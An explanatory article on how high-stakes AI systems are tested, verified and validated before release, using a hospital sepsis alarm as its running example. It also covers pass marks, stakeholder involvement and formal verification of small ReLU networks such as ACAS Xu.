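# Testing and Validating High-Stakes AI Before Release, and the Part of Experts and Affected People

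## What testing before release is, and what makes a system high-stakes

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) produces evidence about whether an AI system is fit for its use. It matters most before release, while the people responsible can still change the system or hold it back before it hurts anyone. A hospital that wants software to warn of sepsis needs this evidence, as does a benefits office that wants to score claims for fraud. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) says TEVV aims to determine that a system meets its design specifications and that it is sufficient for its intended use. The intended use is the stated task, users, people affected, setting and conditions for which someone means to release the system. A system can meet its specifications and still be insufficient for its intended use, so the field has separate terms for different kinds of checking.

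### The four activities

The sepsis alarm reads a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and alerts a nurse when it calculates a high risk of sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill quickly. The hospital's written specification might require alerts to come within a minute of each new blood result, and the alarm to detect at least 80% of the sepsis cases in a set of stored records.

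Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. For a hospital alarm, engineers time the alerts and count the detections. Validation is checking that the system does what is needed in its intended use, so testers must find out whether nurses on the ward act on the alerts and whether patients get treatment sooner. An alarm can pass verification and still fail validation, for example, if the stored records it was tested on came from a different kind of hospital, or if the alerts appear on a screen that nobody watches at night.

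Testing is one way to gather evidence for either purpose. A test is a fixed, repeatable procedure that yields a measurement, such as running the alarm on 1,000 stored records. Evaluation is the broadest term, covering any documented judgement of how far a system meets a set of criteria. It can draw on interviews with nurses as well as test scores.

This arrangement follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, treats evaluation as the general category, verification and validation as evaluations with a particular goal, and testing as one of many methods. According to NIST, an evaluator needs only the specification to verify a system, but to validate it must know the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will run it.

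Software engineers remember the difference between verification and validation as two questions from Barry Boehm, who wrote about it in 1984. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give them as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. Boehm's formal definitions, on the same slides, are narrower. Verification compares the output of each development phase with the requirements from the phase before, and validation checks the finished software against the software requirements. Read literally, these definitions would let a sepsis alarm count as validated if it met its requirements, even if those requirements were badly chosen.

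*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, closes this gap. It defines verification and validation as confirmation by objective evidence. They differ only in what the evidence must confirm: "specified requirements" for verification, and "the requirements for a specific intended use or application" for validation. Validation can begin before the product is finished. *Validation Verification in context*, a diagram from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), applies both checks to the requirements, the design and the finished system in turn. So before anyone writes code, a hospital can ask whether 80% is the right figure to demand.

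ISO/IEC and NIST define testing and evaluation differently. ISO/IEC counts as testing any set of activities that helps people discover or assess a system's properties, including "static testing", where reviewers examine something, such as a dataset, without running it. A doctor who tries to trip up a chatbot is testing it by that definition, but NIST's definition would count this as testing only if the doctor followed a repeatable procedure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, still a draft in February 2026, also departs from NIST's hierarchy. Its 2025 version puts verification and validation at the top, makes testing a separate branch, and treats evaluation as a narrower group of analyses alongside simulation and formal methods (mathematical proof). A company that says it has "evaluated" its system may therefore mean the whole body of evidence or a handful of statistics.

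A less technical disagreement is about whose needs count. NIST's example of validation is an organisation checking that a system it is buying meets its business needs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) refers instead to the needs of "the user, developer, or society". A fraud detector that saves a benefits office money while cutting off eligible claimants could pass if only the office's business needs count, but it should fail if society's needs count too.

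The worst confusion comes from machine learning, where "validation data" means the data that developers use to compare candidate models and tune their settings. In a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks medical device manufacturers to stop using "validation" for tuning in their applications. The request is sensible, since "validated on 50,000 scans" might mean that the developer chose the model because it did well on those scans, in which case its results on them are poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. The vocabulary has not settled, and in August 2026 NIST was still inviting comments on the definitions of all four terms, alongside *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft method for designing assessments.

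### What makes a system high-stakes

A high-stakes system is one whose errors can seriously harm people's lives, health, liberty or livelihoods, or can do lesser harm at very large scale. The stakes depend first on how severe the harm is. A missed case of sepsis can kill, and a wrong fraud flag can leave a family without rent money. Harm is worse when it cannot be reversed. The benefits office can pay the family what it owes them, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. The stakes also depend on how many people one flaw reaches. A faulty scoring rule repeats its mistake in every office that runs it, so it can harm far more people than a careless clerk with a single caseload.

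It also matters whether the people harmed can contest the result. A claimant who receives a letter with reasons and a right of appeal can expose an error, but a patient whom the sepsis alarm missed will probably never learn that there was an alarm. When nobody can object, errors stay hidden after release, so the evidence from before release matters more.

Official criteria overlap with these. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, uses scale, scope, probability and reversibility. In human-rights usage, "scale" usually means the gravity of a harm and "scope" the number of people affected. The EU's AI Act keeps a list of high-risk uses. The criteria for extending it, in *Article 7 amendments to Annex III*, include whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, how much power the organisation has over them, and how easily someone can correct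 or reverse the result. Another criterion in the article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is harm that falls disproportionately on a particular group.

The definition of high-stakes deliberately leaves out probability, although HUDERIA includes it and ISO/IEC defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Testing has to find out how often a system fails. If the definition included probability, a developer could call a system low-stakes by assuming, before testing it, that it seldom fails.

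Some cases are hard to classify. A film recommender with a billion users has enormous scale, but a bad pick only wastes an evening, and the viewer can switch it off. "Lesser harm" has to mean a real setback, or every popular product would count as high-stakes. But scale also makes rare harms numerous. If the recommender served a run of films about suicide to people already at risk, and this did real damage to one user in 100,000, that would be 10,000 people. The recommender is low-stakes, provided its developer has some grounds for thinking that nothing like this happens.

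A spell-checker in a prescription system is high-stakes because it can injure a patient by "correcting" a mistyped drug name to the wrong one. It could, for example, confuse hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The same program in a word processor would be harmless, so the stakes depend on how a technology is used, not on how sophisticated it is. A pharmacist may catch the error, which makes harm less likely but no less severe. A 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, amending the EU's AI Act, similarly aims to limit the term "safety component" to AI that could harm the health and safety of persons or property. A spell-checker that can change the name of a drug seems to fit that wording, while one that only corrects the covering letter does not.

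A general chatbot is high-stakes when people ask it about chest pain, even if most of its conversations are about recipes and its developer says it is not for medical advice. People will ask anyway, and a reply that attributes a heart attack to heartburn may keep someone at home, with no clinician there to notice. The test should probably be whether a developer can foresee the use, and questions about chest pain are very easy to foresee. If only the stated use counted, a developer could make a high-stakes system low-stakes by adding a disclaimer. Counting every conceivable use would be too broad, since even a pocket calculator would be high-stakes because somebody might work out a dose on it.

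### Systems for one task and general-purpose models

The FDA asks the maker of an AI-enabled device to describe the intended users and their training, the setting, the clinical circumstances that lead to use, the degree of automation compared with current care, and how the outputs enter the clinical workflow. The maker of a sepsis alarm can describe all of this because the alarm is a single-purpose system, meaning that its developer fixed the task in advance. A tester can then use the description to decide which patients to sample, which staff to observe and what counts as a failure.

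A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no such list. One person asks it for a poem, another asks about chest pain, and a software company builds it into a tool that writes letters for a benefits office. *Real-World AI Evaluation* uses the term "user entropy" for this variety in how people express their needs, interpret outputs and fit them to their own goals. It also describes a "reality gap" between a model's performance in optimised test conditions and the outcomes with real people. A tester can measure this gap for a sepsis alarm by going to the ward, but a general-purpose model has no single setting where a tester could measure it.

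Nearly every part of TEVV depends on the intended use, so the lack of one makes each step harder. A test plan needs pass marks, which are results set before testing that the system must reach, and no single pass mark suits both writing poems and answering questions about chest pain. Verification needs a specification that an engineer can check, and "be helpful and harmless" is not one. NIST adds that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable in any case. Under NIST's definition, validation cannot start without a known use case, and an on-site trial requires knowing where the system will be used. To estimate how rare a failure is, testers need a sample of the cases the system will handle, which they cannot get for uses nobody has thought of yet. People who attack the model to find its weaknesses have no clear point at which to stop. Outside testers must choose which uses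 to examine, and it is unclear which professions' experts and which affected people they should invite. Whoever approves the release is making one decision for thousands of uses with very different stakes.

Narrowing a general model to a specific use helps to some extent. When a hospital builds one into a tool for drafting discharge letters, the tool has a stated use, and the hospital can validate it for that use. That validation doesn't help someone who types symptoms into the general chatbot. Regulators used to single-purpose products are still working out how to handle general models. MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that the FDA's device centre planned to finalise its 2025 guidance but had yet to set out its thinking on generative AI.

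### Who takes part

The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use. They are often different organisations, and each lacks knowledge the other has. NIST observes that a model developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. End users know their own requirements and context but lack the technical insight. Validation needs both kinds of knowledge. For a sepsis alarm, a few visits to the hospital may be enough to combine them, but the developer of a general-purpose model can hardly visit every deployer.

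A regulator is a public authority with power over the release or use of a system, as the FDA has for medical devices. An outside tester neither built the system nor gains from its release. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the field where the system will be used, so an intensive-care doctor or a social worker can often spot a wrong answer that looks fine to an engineer. Affected people, such as a sedated patient or a benefits claimant, bear the consequences of the system's outputs whether or not they use it.

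ISO/IEC calls all of them "stakeholders", meaning anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe they are affected by it. This broad term obscures how unequal their positions are, since the developer loses money if a release is late, but a patient can die if it is premature. A person or organization can also hold several roles at once. A hospital that writes its own alarm is both developer and deployer, and its nurses are users with expert knowledge who may also suffer from too many useless alerts.

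### The basic measures

Much of the evidence in later stages consists of a few standard numbers. Suppose testers run the sepsis alarm on 1,000 invented patient records, 50 of them for patients with sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it correctly raises no alert, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The other 95 are false alarms, which people report in two ways that are easy to confuse. They make up 10% of patients without sepsis, which is 100% minus the specificity, but 70% of all 135 alerts, which is the rate nurses experience.

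The second figure also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so about 93% of its alerts would be wrong.

Most such systems produce a score, and someone picks the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it, and the patient with sepsis scores higher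 in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a system with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly on the ward if its threshold is poorly chosen.

These measures require a correct yes-or-no answer for every case to compare with the output. For a chatbot's reply about chest pain, someone must first decide what counts as correct.

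A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because of which cases the testers happened to draw. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For 40 detections in 50 cases, a standard method (Wilson's) gives an interval of roughly 67% to 89%. So although the alarm's 80% matches the hospital's specification exactly, its true sensitivity on patients like these could plausibly be nearer 70%. With 400 detections in 500 cases, the interval shrinks to about 76% to 83%. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn. If the stored records came from a hospital with much younger patients, the alarm's sensitivity on the ward could lie well outside the interval.

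## How a test plan is built

A test plan is a document that sets out, before testing begins, how well a system must perform. A hospital testing a sepsis alarm, for example, would use the plan to decide whether a sensitivity of 80% is enough. The people who write the plan state the system's intended use, list what could go wrong and who would be harmed, and turn each hazard into a measurable requirement. They then choose tests and fix pass marks. After that, they run the tests, interpret the results and record what they left untested.

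### Intended use and hazards

The alarm's statement of intended use might be a single paragraph. The software scores every adult on the general wards of one hospital each time new blood results arrive. A high score sends an alert to a nurse's handset, and the nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor if worried. The hospital will not use the software for children, maternity patients or intensive care.

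A hazard is a way in which the system, or people's use of it, could lead to harm. Safety engineers have several methods for finding hazards before they cause an accident. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team asks how each component could fail and what would follow. Systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the actions that control a process. The team asks what happens if an action is missing, unneeded, taken at the wrong time, or stopped too soon. This second method suits AI well because it can find ways the system could cause harm even when no component has failed.

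The four questions identify four hazards when applied to an alert. The software may score a patient with sepsis too low and send no alert. It may send a nurse to a patient who is fine. The alert may arrive after a doctor has started antibiotics. Or the handset may buzz only once, while the nurse is wearing sterile gloves. A team that considered only the score's accuracy would probably miss the last hazard.

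The team records who each hazard could harm, which is sometimes surprising. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but it may do the most harm to the patient in the next bed, whose pain relief comes late. Nurses know about such effects from experience, and patients and their families may know of others, which is a reason to consult them all before the list is final.

### Requirements and tests

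The team has to state each goal in terms it can measure. For example, "Nurses should not ignore the alarm" could become "A nurse reaches the bedside within 15 minutes of an alert." How the team defines a successful alert matters as much as the numbers. If any alert during a patient's stay counts, so does one that comes after treatment has begun. The hospital should therefore count only alerts that come before treatment.

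An abridged plan for the alarm might look like this:

| Hazard | Who bears it | What testers measure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a patient with sepsis | That patient | Share of sepsis cases with an alert before treatment | Replay of stored records |
| Too many false alarms | Nurses and other patients on the ward | Share of alerts that are right | Replay of stored records |
| Nurse does not respond | Patient with sepsis | Share of sepsis cases in which a nurse arrives within 15 minutes of an alert | Simulated shifts, then a trial on the ward |
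| Alarm misses older patients, who often have sepsis without a fever | Those patients | Sensitivity by age group | Replay of stored records |
| Data feed fails and the alarm goes silent | Everyone it monitors | Time until staff get a warning | Engineers disconnect the feed |

Replaying stored records is quick, but it cannot show whether a nurse will go to the bedside when the alarm sounds. A team short of time will still be tempted to use stored records for every test. Buyers of language models face the same temptation with benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance on running such tests. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance begins with defining the evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks to match. NIST also cautions that benchmarks do not suit every need.

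### Why a pass mark on sensitivity alone goes wrong

Suppose the hospital's only pass mark is 90% sensitivity. It replays the records of 10,000 patients, of whom 200 had sepsis, and the alarm achieves 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 180 of the 200 cases. Of the 9,800 patients without sepsis, it raises a false alarm for 10%, which is 980 people. That makes 1,160 alarms, of which 180 are right:

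180 / (180 + 980) = 15.5%

The alarm passes the hospital's test with a sensitivity of 90%, but the pass mark doesn't take false alarms into account, so an alarm that went off for every patient would score 100%. On the ward, nurses meet more than five false alarms for every true one and learn that an alert is usually false. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue. If nurses come to answer only half of the alerts, and those are no more likely to be true than the rest, 90 of the 200 patients with sepsis get help because of the alarm, which makes its useful sensitivity 45%.

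Suppose the team raises the alert threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 97%. The alarm now catches 160 cases and raises 294 false alarms, so about 35% of its alerts are correct. If nurses trust it more and respond to nine alerts in ten, 144 patients get help. This version fails the hospital's pass mark, but it helps 54 more patients than the version that passed.

The response rates here are guesses, and the comparison could reverse if nurses answered nearly every alert, so the plan needs to measure what nurses do. The hospital might set three targets: the alarm catches at least 75% of cases in the records, at least one alert in three is right, and on the ward a nurse reaches at least 65% of all patients with sepsis within 15 minutes of an alert. Testers can check the first two in an afternoon and reject a clearly inadequate alarm before it interrupts anyone's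 work. The third is closest to what the hospital wants, but is slow and expensive to check.

Someone still has to choose these figures, because they can't be calculated from the test data alone. How many false alarms a hospital should accept to catch one more case depends on how short-staffed the wards are and how much harm each delay does.

### Why the marks come before the results

A pass is good evidence only if a bad system would probably have failed. If the records contain 200 sepsis cases, an alarm must detect at least 150 to reach the 75% mark. An alarm that catches 65% of cases in the long run would do so by luck less than 1 time in 400, while one that catches 85% would almost always do so. A pass therefore gives the hospital good reason to think it does not have the weaker alarm.

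Suppose instead that the hospital tests first, counts 130 detections, and then decides that 60% is a reasonable standard for such a difficult condition. The weaker alarm passes, but the stronger one would have passed too. The hospital can't tell from the pass which alarm it has, because it would have chosen a standard to fit either result.

Test results can also mislead when a team picks the measure after seeing them. Suppose a useless alarm is tested on 20 independent measures and has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who reports only the measure that came out well can mislead readers even if the reported result is accurate.

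A hospital may lower the pass mark after seeing the results without anyone being dishonest. By then it has paid for the software and trained its staff, so reasons for a lower standard are easy to find, and some may even be good. But the hospital should then write down the new mark and test the alarm on fresh records, because it can't confirm the mark with the same records it used to choose it.

In *TEVV for Generative AI*, a guide for financial firms, Leung (2026) interprets NIST's risk profile for generative AI as requiring that, before testing starts, firms have documented go/no-go gates and someone with authority to stop the build. NIST's profile is voluntary guidance, however, so a firm that skips these steps doesn't break a NIST rule.

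Fixing the pass marks early has a drawback because the developer can aim at them. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, by the risk consultant Marks (2026), describes how NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework applies Goodhart's law to AI. Under this law, a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. For the alarm, the hospital can also tell the developer the pass marks but withhold the test records. The developer can then work towards catching 75% of cases but cannot tune the software to those 200 patients.

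### Running, interpreting and recording the gaps

Testers then run the plan as written and note every departure from it, such as a week of missing blood results. Whether a system passes can depend on details that the plan left open. The version of the alarm with the higher threshold caught 160 of 200 cases, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 85%. The alarm passes if the 75% mark applies to the observed share, but narrowly fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval. Either rule is defensible, but the team should have chosen one before anybody saw the results.

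Teams also like to combine their results into one overall score. NIST (2025) presents "measurement trees", which summarise different kinds of test data together and let readers explore what is beneath the summary. This is better than a bare average, but a release should not depend on the combined score alone, because a good result on one hazard can offset a bad result on another that affects different people. For example, the sepsis alarm could score well overall because it warns quickly of broken data feeds, even if it misses sepsis in older patients.

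The last step is to write down what nobody tested. For the alarm, this might include patients who arrive from another hospital with half their records, nights when the ward is two nurses short, and anything that happens after the next update to the records software. Before relying on an evaluation, Marks would ask "What didn't we test?", along with what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, and which assumptions or limitations affected the results.

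These questions are especially useful to a buyer who has only the vendor's results. Marks points out that an impressive benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a system will work for the buyer. Hospitals have had this problem with sepsis software. Outside researchers found that a widely used model from the company Epic did much worse than Epic had reported. The list of gaps also lets the hospital avoid using the alarm on any group of patients it has not been tested on.

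### TEVV-Athlon and CIRCLE

The TEVV-Athlon draft, a framework on which NIST took comments until October 2026, divides testing into four stages, which Marks lists as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. It then works out what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and interprets them for the people making the decision. NIST does not supply a standard list of tests that every system must pass.

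The method produces a "TEVV-Athlon", which NIST describes as an assessment that uses a set of Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the sepsis alarm, the concept might be whether nurses can rely on it, and two Blocks under that concept could be the share of alerts that are correct and the time nurses take to respond. A simulated night shift could be an Event, and a program that extracts response times from the handset logs could be a Tool. The scheme is useful because each piece of data has to relate to something the organisation has said it wants to know.

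The weakness of this approach may be that it starts from objectives. If those are the organisation's own, testers will measure the delay in pain relief for the patient in the next bed only if somebody in the organisation thought to make it an objective.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage method for the validation part of TEVV. The method begins with people outside the technical team and is meant to turn their priorities into things evaluators can measure. One example is a chatbot for schools, where the worry is that teachers and pupils will let the chatbot do their thinking.

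| Stage | Work in the classroom example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | School leaders, teachers and communities state their concerns, including over-reliance | Context brief |
| Identify | Evaluators decide what over-reliance would look like and design tests for it | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers with varied experience, from different schools, use the chatbot in trials | Evaluation execution plan |
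| Compare | Evaluators track how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Evaluators discuss the findings with those involved and explain them in plain language | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Schools watch for changes in use and in learning | Continuous monitoring plan |

Counting unchecked quizzes makes "over-reliance" measurable, just as timing a nurse's walk to the bedside does for "ignoring the alarm". CIRCLE helps more with this step than simply telling evaluators to write measurable requirements, because they must first agree on what the worry means and then on what behaviour would reveal it. Schwartz and colleagues also suggest recruiting extra people who do not use AI and giving their answers more weight, since a system can affect people who never use it.

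The method has limitations. "Outside the technical team" includes executives and head teachers, who have more say than patients or pupils, so evaluators still need to invite patients or pupils specifically. The method is also slower and more expensive than automated tests, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams could not sustain it alone. Finally, the classroom example illustrates how evidence would pass from stage to stage, but it doesn't show that an evaluation run this way predicts harm any better than a simpler one.

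Schwartz and colleagues list "finalized metrics" among the products of CIRCLE's fourth stage, after the trials have begun to produce data. That is reasonable for research into how people use a chatbot. But a hospital using CIRCLE to decide on a release would have to finalise its metrics and pass marks by the end of the second stage, or it would be choosing them after seeing results.

### Developmental and operational testing

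Armed forces have long divided their test plans into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check a new radio or missile against its specification while they can still change the design. This often happens in a laboratory or on a test range, with the manufacturer's staff doing much of the work. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the equipment in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The testers then judge whether the equipment is effective, meaning a unit can do its job with it, and suitable, which includes whether troops can maintain it, learn to use it and depend on it.

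The division corresponds roughly to verification and validation, and it also determines who does the testing. In the United States, Congress created a separate office in 1983 to oversee operational tests. US law bars a contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests of major systems, unless they would have the same role in combat. For example, an engineer who knows that a radio needs to be restarted twice can't do it for the soldier during the test.

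For the sepsis alarm, replaying records and disconnecting the data feed are developmental tests, and the developer can reasonably run them. The simulated shifts and the ward trial are operational tests, which need the hospital's own nurses, including some who skipped the training. Nobody from the developer should be there to explain what an alert means. In the example above, the alarm that nurses learned to ignore would have passed if it had faced only the developmental tests.

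A strict division means that problems are found late. If nurses first try the alarm after the software is finished, the hospital may discover that one buzz is not enough only when changing it is expensive. Defence planners therefore try to make early tests somewhat more like real use and to share data between the two kinds of test. A hospital can do this cheaply by letting three nurses try a mock-up in the first month, as long as it doesn't count their opinions as a pass.

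### Fixed marks and general-purpose models

Fixed marks look much less practical for a general-purpose model, whose most important abilities may be ones nobody expected when the plan was written. Test methods also change quickly, so a mark that once seemed demanding may be trivial within months. A developer who keeps to the plan could therefore measure the wrong things.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, argues in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that advanced general-purpose systems pose unique testing challenges and need separate, detailed guidance. TechNet (2025), an association whose members include many leading developers, welcomed NIST's plan for an overarching framework. NIST did not expect to prescribe particular methods in its proposed standard because methods are changing so much. These are good arguments against one set of official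 tests for everyone. They are easily stretched into arguments against a developer writing down its own pass marks before it tests, but they are much weaker against that practice.

A pass mark can be set for a single use and a single hazard. For a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain, emergency doctors could write 300 messages describing heart attacks and 300 describing heartburn. The developer might then require the chatbot to urge emergency care for at least 297 of the heart attack messages and no more than 60 of the heartburn messages. The limit on false alarms matters because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score on the heart attack messages.

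A pass mark fixed in advance can still be changed. Schwartz and colleagues expect metrics and protocols to need adjustment once testing begins, and they ask evaluators to document each departure. Adaptive clinical trials follow a stricter rule, in which the designers specify beforehand what may change during the trial and on what evidence. A model developer could likewise date each change, give the reason, and apply a looser pass mark only to results that nobody has seen yet.

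An unplanned finding can be enough to block a release, but the case for release should rest on marks that the developer fixed beforehand. If a tester finds by accident that the model will coach someone through hiding an eating disorder, the developer should be able to stop the release at once, even though no mark covered it. An unplanned success deserves more suspicion, because the developer may have tried many things and noticed the one that went well.

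This reply does not cover uses that nobody foresaw. The developer cannot list hazards or set pass marks for those uses, so the plan should record them as untested. For a sepsis alarm, that entry might run to a page, and the hospital can shorten it by restricting who uses the alarm. For a general-purpose model on open release, the entry covers most of what people will do with it, so the developer's decision has to rest far more on judgement than the hospital's does.

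## Verification against a specification

An AI system's specification can set requirements for its data, the ordinary software around the model, and the model itself. A hospital buying a sepsis alarm might require that at least 15% of the training records come from patients over 80, and that no patient appear in both the training and the test records. A short script can check both requirements. Engineers can review and test the code that fetches blood results and converts their units as they would any other program.

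The learned part is harder to verify. Suppose the hospital requires that a higher lactate reading, with everything else unchanged, never lowers a patient's score, because lactate tends to rise in severe sepsis. Testers could run a million pairs of records without finding a violation and still miss one. Such tests can support a statistical claim that violations are rare, but showing that there are none requires proving the property for every input in a region at once, which is the aim of formal verification.

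ISO/IEC write such a property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. In their example, the precondition covers every slightly darker or lighter version of a photo of a dog, and the postcondition requires the output to be "dog". A program called a verifier looks for an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. Any such input is a counterexample that engineers can run. The property holds if the verifier can show that no counterexample exists.

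### A proof for a very small network

A neural network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum and apply a fixed function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = h1 − h2

The precondition is that x1 lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.1, 0.3]. The postcondition is that y stays above −0.3.

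Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Since 2·x1 lies in [0.8, 1.2], 2·x1 − x2 lies in [0.5, 1.1]. Likewise, x1 + x2 lies in [0.5, 0.9]. Neither sum is ever negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and h1 and h2 have those ranges. The output therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.9 and 1.1 − 0.5, which is [−0.4, 0.6]. The lower limit is below −0.3, so the proof fails.

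But no input gives −0.4. The first unit falls to 0.5 only when x1 is 0.4, and the second reaches 0.9 only when x1 is 0.6. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent although they share their inputs. The remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of bare numbers. Both units stay active (above zero) throughout the region, so

y = (2·x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = x1 − 2·x2

This lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

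Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, in which a verifier carries limits from the inputs through each layer to the output. In ISO/IEC's draft, a method is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property. The first calculation went wrong because interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete.

### Relaxation, branching and the worst case

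The formula was exact because both units were always active. The next question is whether y stays above −0.5 when x1 ranges over [0, 0.6]. The sum 2·x1 − x2 can now be anything from −0.3 to 1.1, so the first unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others, and no single linear formula describes its output.

One way forward is relaxation, which replaces the bent ReLU function with a straight line that never rises above it. For any slope a between 0 and 1, h1 is at least a·(2·x1 − x2). The second unit is still always active, which gives

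y ≥ (2a − 1)·x1 − (1 + a)·x2

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.9 with a = 0 and −0.6 with a = 1, and neither is high enough to prove the property. With a = 0.5, the x1 term vanishes and the lowest value is −0.45, which is high enough. A good verifier searches for slopes like this one.

The other way is branching, in which the verifier splits the region into the part where the first unit is active and the part where it is inactive. In the active part, y = x1 − 2·x2 and x1 is at least half of x2, so y is at least −0.45. In the inactive part, y = −x1 − x2 and x1 is at most half of x2, which gives the same lower bound. Branching always settles the question eventually for a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic, but each unit that can switch may double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

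No known verification method is fast on every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to take any puzzle that involves assigning true or false to variables to satisfy a list of conditions, and turn it into a ReLU network and a property. An input of the kind the verifier is looking for exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which computer scientists have found no efficient method. This limit applies to the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, they didn't need to split on the rest.

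### Aircraft that must not collide

Those experiments concerned ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left, or turn strongly right.

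This was a good case for formal verification because the inputs were few and had physical meanings, so people could write down what they wanted the network to do. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One, which took more than five hours to prove, was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another property failed, which exposed an input where a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The verifier ran out of time on a few questions.

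Progress since then has been fast. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, posed the same ten properties as 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers solved all 186, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve. The competition's regular track also grew, from eight teams and 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026.

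The 2026 winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, combines optimised slopes with branching. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, or 94%. Finding a counterexample also counts as solving a question, so a high share does not mean the networks behaved well.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
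| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters (the values a network learns in training) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 138-million-parameter classifier had only 18 questions, and in some of them only a single pixel could change. Vision transformers are much smaller but much harder to verify, because their calculations are nonlinear in more complicated ways than ReLU. The ones in that benchmark had already been cut down to two or three layers to make verification more feasible. Large language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters,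 so proving anything comparable about a whole chatbot is a long way off.

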